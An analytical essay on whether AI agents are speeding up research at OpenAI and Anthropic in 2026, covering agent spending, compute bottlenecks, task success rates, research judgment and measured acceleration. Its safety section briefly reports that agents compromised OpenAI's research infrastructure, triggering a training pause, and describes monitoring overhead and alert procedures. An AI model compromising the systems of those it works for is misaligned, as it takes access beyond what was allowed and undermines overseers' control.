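From September to October, the median rose 62% and the 90th percentile rose 105%, which widened the gap between them. OpenAI concludes that its heaviest users are pulling further ahead, but the gap was wider in August than in October.

Growth was even faster earlier in the year. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in the research department, measured by AI-generated text, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. The investor and blogger Tunguz gives a median of $14 a day for late March, which would mean a roughly 40-fold rise by mid-August. If OpenAI's stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year, it grew only about 1.6-fold over those months. So the company must have moved computing power to agents from other uses, or used agents that generate more dollars' worth of text per chip.

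A company can't keep moving chips from other uses to agents for long. Suppose agents take up 1% of the company's computing power, their use grows 62% a month, and the company's total computing power grows 3.3-fold a year. Unless each chip does more, the agents will need all of that computing power in about a year, leaving nothing for customers, experiments or final training runs.

Spending would also become implausibly high. If median use kept growing 62% a month, it would rise about 327-fold in a year, from $2,400 to more than $780,000 a day. At that rate, a thousand researchers working 250 days a year would use nearly $200 billion worth of agent time. The growth has to slow, probably within months.

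Output need not slow along with the use of agents, because the two never grew at the same rate. Median use quadrupled between mid-August and October. By the formula above, this would have raised output per researcher by 15% if inference compute made up a tenth of research spending, and by 52% if it made up three-tenths. Cunningham and colleagues could find no data on the actual share. Better agents could also do more work for the same $2,400.

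### What the agents really cost

When OpenAI uses its own models, it pays for chips, buildings and electricity rather than list prices. The cost of an hour of agent time therefore depends on how the chips would otherwise have been used. The list price is a fair measure of the revenue OpenAI gives up if a customer would have bought the hour, but if the chips would have been idle overnight, the hour costs little more than electricity.

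These costs are falling, partly because of AI. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped OpenAI cut the cost of running models for customers by 20%. A company could run 1.25 times as many agents for the same money, enough for about two weeks of growth at 62% a month. OpenAI also plans to start using its own chip by the end of 2026. In tests, the chip produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as much text per watt as the commercial systems OpenAI compared it with. Even a 1.9-fold gain across all of OpenAI's chips would be enough for only about six weeks of growth at that rate.

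A steady fall in prices matters more than any single saving. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index showing that the price AI users pay per million tokens fell from over $2 in June to 99 cents in early September. If prices kept halving every three months while the number of tokens grew 62% a month, the median researcher's daily use in October 2027 would be worth about $49,000 instead of $780,000. A thousand researchers would use about $12 billion worth a year, which a very large AI company might conceivably afford.

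That rate of decline probably overstates how fast prices fall for OpenAI's researchers. An index like this can fall when customers switch to cheaper models, but researchers building the next frontier model have reason to use the most capable one available. Falling list prices would also make growth in use, measured in dollars, look slower than it was, because the same tokens would cost less.

Some companies that do pay list prices are already limiting what they spend on AI. ITPro reports that Uber encouraged staff to use AI heavily, spent its whole AI budget for the year in four months and then capped each user's spending. Accenture told staff to stop using AI for basic tasks.

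### Experiments need chips too

Even if AI agents cost nothing, researchers would still need compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI devoted 90% of its research compute to experiments in 2024. That share does not seem unusual, since Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

Economists often describe this kind of dependence with a constant-elasticity production function:

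Y = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is research effort, K is experimental compute, and L is effective labour, meaning the work of people and agents measured as the equivalent number of unaided researchers. The weight γ sets the importance of computing power relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power, but if σ is below 1, it can't. When σ is exactly 1, the function becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the form of Greenblatt's rough formula.

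Suppose that a team starts with one unit of each, that the weights are equal, and that σ is one half. The function then simplifies to

Y = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

If agents multiply effective labour by four and the chips stay the same, Y is 1 / (0.5 + 0.125), or 1.6. With unlimited labour, the 0.125 falls to zero and Y reaches only 2. The next table gives results for other values of σ.

| σ | Labour rises 4-fold | Labour rises 16-fold | Unlimited labour |
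|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25x | 1.26x | 1.26x |
| 0.5 | 1.6x | 1.9x | 2x |
| 1 | 2x | 4x | No limit |
| 2 | 2.25x | 6.25x | No limit |

With σ at one half, the limit is always twice K, so it rises as a company buys chips. Once labour is abundant, output per researcher grows about as fast as experimental compute per researcher. Output per researcher could therefore still grow exponentially, but even with much better agents it would grow only at the yearly rate estimated above for computing power per head, 1.1-fold to 1.65-fold.

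OpenAI's survey gives a little evidence about σ. The headcount that researchers would trade for their agents implied an uplift of 1.67x, while the computing power they would trade implied only 1.34x under Greenblatt's formula. With equal weights and σ at one half, the answer about computing power implies 1.75x, which is close to the 1.67x from headcount. The researchers may therefore regard chips as hard to replace, though other combinations of γ and σ would fit just as well.

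### An attempt to measure the limit

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over that period relative to researchers' wages. Companies should have responded by buying far more of it per employee if they can easily replace labour with it, and only modestly more if they can't.

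On this measure σ was 2.58, meaning companies gave each employee about six times as much computing power whenever its price halved relative to wages. An AI company with σ that high could keep speeding up its research by adding agents, even with a fixed supply of chips.

But companies may have bought more computing power because their experiments had grown. A method that works on a small model can fail on a large one, so researchers may need to test it on one nearly as large as the company's best. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced computing power in the function with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. Those experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than chips became cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding labour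 achieves nothing without more experiments.

The data aren't enough to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and all predate the coding agents of 2025 and 2026. Headcounts include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. The largest gap is in experimental compute. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

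A constant error in that ratio would not matter, but the ratio may well have changed over ten years. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of 90%, which implies that the same company used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training in the same year. The two sources may define research and training differently.

The higher estimate is also sensitive to the method and data used. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power another way, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, the level at which extra labour can always make up for scarce chips. When they used only data from 2020 onward, it was 1.49, with too much uncertainty to rule out a value below 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical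 paper, models what happens when agents do the work of researchers on a fixed stock of chips, but explicitly sets aside the possibility that experiments become the bottleneck.

### Ideas that pay off only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that large experiments have mattered a great deal to past discoveries. The researchers retrained small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade, then measured how much computing power each improvement saved. Most reduced the computing power needed by less than half. Together, the tested improvements made training about eight times as efficient at the smallest scale, far short of an earlier estimate that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

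They found that two changes explained much of the difference because their benefits grew with the size of the training run. The first was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage was about eightfold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extending that trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. The second was a better way to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data, which added a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that the study could reconstruct.

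The results suggest that using many agents may not remove the need for large experiments. A team that tests a hundred ideas on tiny models might discard one as important as the Transformer because it looks only slightly better than the alternatives. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power may slow both the discovery of such ideas and the gains from using them.

Larger budgets also make it harder to separate the effect of better ideas from that of more chips. When a company trains the same design on ever larger budgets, the design's advantage over an LSTM keeps growing, even without any new discovery. In one of the paper's examples, a series of models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to the standard Transformer. Some of the progress credited to researchers' ideas may therefore have come from spending on chips.

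The largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure comes from extrapolating a trend far beyond the data. A modest error in the trend would change the figure substantially. The study also stops at 2023 and does not test better training data or reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Researchers can check other kinds of improvement at a small scale, including most of those the study tested.

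### Can AI make experiments go further?

People who doubt that chips will hold back research mainly argue that AI can help researchers get more from the same computing power by running smaller experiments, choosing better ones, or running each one more efficiently.

If an experiment at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand small experiments for the price of one full-size experiment. Researchers already do this, so the practice will add to future growth only if AI makes small experiments better predictors. Small experiments can be very misleading, as the history of the Transformer shows. Researchers have learned from that history to compare methods at several sizes and see whether one method's advantage grows, and agents could run many more of these comparisons.

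Choosing experiments well can save as much computing power as making them smaller. If better selection raises the share of experiments that produce useful results from 10% to 20%, the same chips produce twice as many useful results. Agents could also catch mistakes before a run starts, but it is less clear whether they can judge which ideas are worth testing.

AI can also make computation more efficient. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose improvements cut a language model's training time by 1%. Larger savings are possible, but some are inherently limited. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that low-level code that uses chips at 50% efficiency can improve by no more than a factor of two.

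In the earlier example, fourfold labour produced 1.6 times as much research. If AI also halved the computing power each experiment needs, the same chips could run twice as many experiments, and research output would be 2.7 times the original level. To keep output doubling every six months once labour was abundant, a company's experimental capacity per researcher would have to rise fourfold a year. If its chips per researcher rose 1.3-fold a year, the computing power needed for each experiment would have to fall by about two-thirds every year.

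A threefold annual gain is plausible, since Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency improves at about that rate. But Whitfill and Wu point out that such gains do not increase the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, because a more efficient method makes experiments and final models more powerful by the same factor. The company can run three times as many experiments only if it tests at last year's level of ability. How much the gains help therefore depends largely on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the best models.

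### The supply of computing power

The world's stock of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year, which means it doubles every seven months. That is very fast for physical equipment, but the computing power used to train models may be growing faster. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.1-fold a year for notable models. If the largest training runs kept growing at that rate while a company's stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year, the number of full-size experiments it could run would fall by about a fifth each year. If its staff also doubled that year, the number per researcher would fall by 60%.

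Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on the future supply of computing power, and Gundlach and colleagues add regulation and the semiconductor supply chain. Cheaper or better agents don't directly remove any of these limits, but they can help indirectly, because a company with more capable models may earn more and spend the revenue on chips. Cunningham and colleagues think it is self-evident that this loop is already operating, though they expect it to act more slowly than software improvements. If the loop weakened, agents and experiments would compete more directly for the chips a company already had.

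### Safety restrictions in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also chose to leave some of their capacity unused in 2026. On 20 July, after learning that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company's new safety requirements slow model releases. OpenAI had also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

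A short pause does not necessarily change the long-run rate of growth. If output per researcher doubles every six months and a pause delays everything by two weeks, output on any later date is about 5% lower than it would have been, but it still doubles every six months. Growth slows only if pauses become longer or more frequent, or if safety work takes up a rising share of time and chips.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model at the time, because of evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. About 85% of those chips went to other models, so the total allocation fell by only around 2%. Although researchers ran a record number of experiments that month, they may not have been able to run the ones they most wanted.

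Monitoring adds a continuing overhead, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers. That includes training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that monitoring also covers all use of Astra with tools. With a fixed number of chips, a 20% overhead reduces the agent work they can run by about 17%. Like the pause, this lowers output once, and it would slow growth only if the overhead kept rising. Even with this overhead, researchers' median use of agents quadrupled in the two months after monitoring expanded.

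Monitoring also takes people's time. When it flags something, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. As with code review, this work will grow with the hours agents work unless the monitoring becomes more accurate or people delegate more of the checking.

OpenAI has put more people on safety and alignment. Documented research effort grew more in that area than in any other between January and September in absolute terms, and its growth picked up after July. Safety findings are useful research too, so the move doesn't by itself reduce output per researcher, but it leaves fewer people to make models more capable than if OpenAI had assigned the same staff to that work. If a tenth of the people working on capabilities moved to safety, capabilities research would slow by about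 5% under the function with equal weights and σ at one half.

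## Can AI take over the research judgment that people still supply?

A badly chosen experiment can use as much computing power as a good one, and people at AI companies still choose most of the experiments. Anthropic compares the kinds of work it gives Claude with the stages of an employee's career. New employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing a button that doesn't work. More experienced employees are given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and work out the method themselves. The most senior employees decide which problems are worth working on. Agents now beat people at some specified tasks and can often work out how to reach a goal, but there is much less evidence that they can choose goals well.

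### Work with a fixed goal

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The code must run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

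The speed-up factor therefore doubled about every 2.7 months, but the time saved grew much less. If the original code ran for 100 minutes, Opus 4 would cut that to 33 minutes and Mythos Preview to just under two, so the older model had already achieved two-thirds of the possible saving. The factor matters more to a researcher who wants to fit as many runs as possible onto the same chips, while the time saved matters more to one who needs a single result.

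Neither number predicts how much faster a company's real training could become, because the test starts from the same code each time, whereas engineers and earlier agents have probably removed the most obvious waste from the company's own code.

A burst of output after a new model arrives may not last, because people and agents tend to make the easy improvements first. Suppose the model makes 80 improvements to a codebase possible, and each month its agents find half of those that remain. They find 40 in the first month, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. A manager who assumed the first month's pace would hold for a year would expect 480, six times as many as exist. Better models can make more improvements possible, but for exponential growth each new model has to add more than the last.

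The gains may also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI improves quickly at certain kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of algorithmic improvement. The improvements that AI is slow to find would then hold back research.

### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI has measured how often agents complete the tasks that its researchers give them. OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026, the success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

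OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of agents with a classification from Epoch AI, which modelled it on O*NET, a long-established system for classifying all kinds of work. The classification divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. The table's rates for particular tasks come from OpenAI, except for two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Its rates for broader categories come from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

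| Work | Success rate without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Agents succeed more than twice as often at monitoring training runs as at launching them, although both tasks belong to the running phase. Task length may explain part of the spread in success rates, since checking on a training run can be a small job and writing code for a serving system a large one. A researcher who hands all her monitoring to agents may still write much of her own infrastructure code.

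In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, this method gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The uncertain tasks probably include many that call for judgment, because it is hard to tell whether a research direction was a good choice. OpenAI also dropped any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated its method for the November report, so the two reports' rates may not be directly comparable.

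Success rates can also change because researchers delegate a different mix of tasks, even if the agents stay the same. Suppose researchers hand over 20 monitoring tasks and 80 pieces of inference code in one month. At the rates in the table, agents would succeed at 36% of them. If the mix later shifts to 60 monitoring tasks and 40 pieces of code, the same agents would succeed at 57%. Success rates can also fall as agents improve, if people respond by giving them harder work. According to Infobae, OpenAI has warned that changes in what researchers delegate may account for part of the improvement.

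Anthropic's rates look much higher. On the most open-ended work that its staff give Claude, where an engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But Anthropic counts a session as a success if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing correction, and it sorts sessions by difficulty instead of by how long the work would take a person. Claude also does the judging. The two companies' figures therefore don't show whose agents are better.

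How much a success rate is worth to a researcher depends on what a failure costs her. Suppose she gives an agent tasks that would take her T hours each, spends c hours on instructing it and checking the result, and redoes the task herself whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, her uplift on these tasks is

U = T / (c + (1 − p) × T)

If a task takes an engineer three hours to do herself and half an hour to hand over and check, an agent with a 23% success rate gives an uplift of 1.07x, and one with a 46% success rate gives 1.42x. The rate can double only once more, to 92%, but that would raise the uplift to 4.1x, because each failure leaves her with three hours of work, while handing over and checking a task takes only half an hour. Even a perfect agent would give no more than 6x unless she also spent less time checking. In practice she would often repair a failed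 attempt instead of starting again, so an unreliable agent is more useful than the formula implies.

OpenAI's researchers already find the agents useful. In a small internal poll described by Infobae, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024.

### Sixteen minutes or two hours?

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a much less impressive figure for OpenAI. He estimates that its agents' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, is 16 minutes, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. His figure for Google is about nine minutes. In September he had described OpenAI's 80% horizon as flat at about 15 minutes up to July. Using the November data, he finds that it grew between June and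 October, but far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implies.

A nearly flat horizon seems hard to square with a success rate that doubled in seven months. Both can be true, because the two measures depend on different parts of the curve that relates success to task length. A common way to describe this curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(length)

Here p is the success rate, a sets the overall level, and b is how steeply success falls each time task length doubles. If we take 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of OpenAI's two groups of tasks, we can work out a and b for each month.

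| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third. Agents became much better at long tasks but only slightly more dependable on short ones. These values are rough, especially at 80%, because the calculation extends a curve from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is also partly luck, since his figure includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't.

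An 80% horizon can stay short because some failures don't depend on task length. If 15% of requests fail because the researcher was unclear or a tool broke, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80%. It may only do that on very short tasks. A better model would not fix the broken tools, though it might help the agent recognize unclear requests and ask for clarification.

The two readings therefore don't conflict, but Naam's is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that researchers can hand over tasks as long as the benchmark horizons. On METR's own tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours. Forecasters also extend METR's results to newer models by assuming that the horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam finds that these estimates are 33 times his figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google.

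Some of the gap comes from how METR defines task length. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and someone who knows the project well might be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four to explain. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a program can grade as right or wrong, and much real research can't be graded that way.

A 50% success rate does much more for output per person when failures are easy to spot, as the earlier formula assumes, than when they are hidden. According to TechRadar, agents at OpenAI often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Deciding which results to trust is part of research judgment, and longer tasks give an agent more chances to make mistakes.

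### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgment directly. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them, it found a moment when the researcher temporarily led the work off course. It then showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. It chose the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

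Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't fair, because it chose only moments when the researcher could have done better. Suppose the 129 detours came from 1,000 decisions, and the researcher chose well in the other 871. A model that took over every decision would improve on 83 of the detours. If it chose worse than the researcher in 40% of the other cases, it would replace 348 good decisions with worse ones.

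Another weakness is that the judge had information on how the researcher's choice turned out but had to estimate how the model's would have, and it might be biased towards suggestions that resemble its own. The comparison between models is more informative because they were all tested on the same moments. This kind of judgment probably improved, but the amount is uncertain because, with 129 cases, chance alone could shift each percentage by eight or nine points.

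These choices are also smaller than the ones senior researchers make. Deciding whether a problem is worth a month of work takes more judgment than picking the next test in a debugging session. Still, Anthropic argues that everyday research is largely a chain of these smaller steps. A model could already help by giving a second opinion, if the researcher can tell when to take its advice.

### Whole projects

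In April 2026, Anthropic reported letting Claude agents run a whole research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem known as weak-to-strong supervision. This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

Researchers in this field measure how much of the gap a method closes between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scored 60% and the strong model 80%, a method that recovered half of the gap would score 70%. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, which would be a score of 64.6% in this example. The agents recovered 97%, which would be 79.4%, using about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

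The result is impressive even though the agents ran for many more hours than the two people worked. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. With a fixed score to improve, the project was more like the training-code test than like research in which nobody knows what success would look like. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and it may have suited little beyond the small models in the experiment. Someone with good judgment would try to choose a score that penalises such methods, and people still made that choice.

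Anthropic reports the same division across its research, where Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remains far behind them at choosing goals.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reaches a similar view of the company's daily work. According to Infobae, staff told METR that research there advances mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In the statement published by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't tell how close AI is to making those contributions.

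### Who had the ideas for OpenAI's models?

OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas for two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, researchers in pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) credited people with every central idea they named. They said models had only helped carry the ideas out.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, the pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. According to Infobae, one credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers in safety monitoring and in post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after pretraining, still credited people with all the ideas they named.

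This change occurred in one area within about two and a half months, and the evidence for it is a few people's recollections. Researchers may remember their own contributions better than an agent's, or may be struck by the rare times an agent surprised them. Counting only central ideas also leaves out a lot. The change Codex suggested may have been worth as much as the idea it rescued, if that idea would otherwise have failed. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces, which would be easier to track over time than interviews.

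OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. It is the company's first public model with that rating, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). A model could get this rating even if people still had most of the ideas, since it can speed up development a great deal by building and testing them.

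Staff still think people are better than AI agents at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some complained of "AI slop", low-quality output that they had to review closely before scaling anything up. One pretraining researcher quoted in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* felt they were better than the agents at telling which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all confident that this would last.

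### Is judgment the scarce input?

Anthropic's argument that research can speed up without better AI judgment depends on most progress being incremental. Anthropic counts the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each piece of text) among the few ideas that changed the field, and notes that such ideas arrive years apart. Between them, progress depends mostly on how many experiments people can run and how quickly they get results.

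Rare ideas can still account for most of the gains. Two changes, one of them the Transformer, produced most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. A company that missed both would have fallen far behind, even if it was excellent at small improvements. But much of the benefit came later, from building larger models, and agents can help with that work.

Agents can be useful even if judgment is scarce. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, agents that lack taste can do some parts of research but not others, so human labour becomes the bottleneck. Each additional unit of inference compute is then worth less, because people can't direct all the work the agents could do.

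Which side is right depends partly on how many ideas a company can test. Suppose a team has 100 ideas, and the best is worth one unit, the second-best half a unit, the third-best a third, and so on. A team with perfect judgment tests the best ones first, while a team with no judgment picks at random.

| Ideas tested | Value with perfect judgment | Average value when picking at random |
|---|---|---|
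| 10 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Perfect judgment makes the team's work more than five times as valuable if it can test only ten of the 100 ideas, but judgment about their order adds nothing if it can test them all. Cheap agents therefore reduce the need for judgment wherever a test needs little besides labour, as in much debugging and small-scale optimisation. When each test needs a large share of the company's chips, the team can still test only a few ideas, as in the top rows of the table, and good judgment remains very valuable. Someone also has to think of the 100 ideas, and a list without the Transformer would be worth much less however thoroughly the agents tested it.

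AI's research judgment may improve as models get better. Anthropic points out that AI systems were once bad at explaining jokes, working out what other people believe and solving linguistic riddles, and later became good at them. Research judgment might follow the same path. It may be harder to train, though, because a person can tell within seconds whether an explanation of a joke is right, while it can take months and a large training run to learn whether a research direction was good. Companies do have records of past experiments and their results, which they could use to test a model's choices, as in the next-step comparison.

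### Consequences for output per person

If most progress is incremental and agents can do it, output per person can keep rising until it is limited by the time people spend choosing directions. If that originally took 5% of their time, the limit would be 20x. Better AI judgment would be especially valuable at that point. If a model's suggestions halved the time people needed to choose directions, the limit would rise to 40x, even if the model never chose a direction alone.

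That assumes people can steer many more projects without steering each one worse. Some Anthropic staff doubt how well they keep up. One described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. Handing over experiments could also weaken researchers' judgment in the long run, if they learn which results to trust partly by running experiments themselves.

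If good ideas are scarce, output per person rises much more slowly than the number of experiments. In the example with 100 ideas, a researcher with perfect judgment who goes from 10 tests to 20 gains about 0.7 units of value. With a longer list of the same kind, each further doubling, to 40 tests and then to 80, would add about 0.7 more. Her experiments would grow exponentially, but her useful output would grow only linearly. A better supply of ideas could restore exponential growth, so the reports that Codex has contributed to pretraining ideas matter more than another doubling in the number of experiments.

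If agents could choose the problems as well as solve them, output per engineer would become a poor measure of research. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research automatable once AI working without help can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at equal cost. They note that a company could reach this point and still employ researchers, because of regulation or because organisations are slow to change. Hiring or dismissing researchers would then change output per researcher without changing the pace of research. Research per dollar or per unit of computing power would be a better measure.

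Even if AI takes over this judgment, research output would not necessarily grow exponentially. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because fully automated researchers could still find each improvement harder than the last or run short of computing power and data.

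## Has AI progress itself sped up?

If researchers get several times as much useful work done, the models they build should improve faster, unless improvements also become harder to find. The public record shows a clear acceleration in 2024, before coding agents could have caused it, and fairly steady progress since. Evidence from inside Anthropic points to a second acceleration, starting in October 2025. AI probably caused most of this second acceleration, but the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

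### The public trend

Steady progress raises the ECI by the same number of points every year and doubles METR's time horizon at regular intervals. Epoch AI therefore takes the logarithm of the time horizon before testing for acceleration, so that every doubling counts equally.

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, when growth in the best score sped up by 90%. METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Both dates roughly match the rise of reasoning models and AI companies' growing focus on reinforcement learning.

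Coding agents can't explain this acceleration. Anthropic's engineers merged no more code per person in 2024 than in earlier years, and Claude Code came out only in February 2025. A new training method can evidently speed up progress a great deal without any large rise in output per engineer. It also seems possible for output per engineer to rise sharply without progress speeding up, because code per engineer at Anthropic has grown eightfold since then while the best public score has kept rising in a roughly straight line.

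OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year looks slightly faster than Epoch AI's 14. But OpenAI's figure starts in August 2025 instead of late 2024, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that, according to OpenAI, its models score higher on its own version of the index than on the original. The small difference between the two rates may therefore not reflect faster progress. A doubling of the pace, to about 28 points a year, would be easier to see.

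### Anthropic's test for a doubling

Estimates of how much AI progress has sped up have risen towards the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5x. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7x, and METR's assessment in November gave 1.9x.

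Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. thezvi concedes that without these models, one could argue that ability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept growing at its old pace. The distinction between a single jump and a lasting speedup matters for forecasting. If a company's score normally rises by 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 9, progress looks 1.9 times as fast that year, but the next year's gain is 10 points again.

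The 1.9x estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, which doesn't include every source of uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and the estimate falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from other companies. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3x or 3x.

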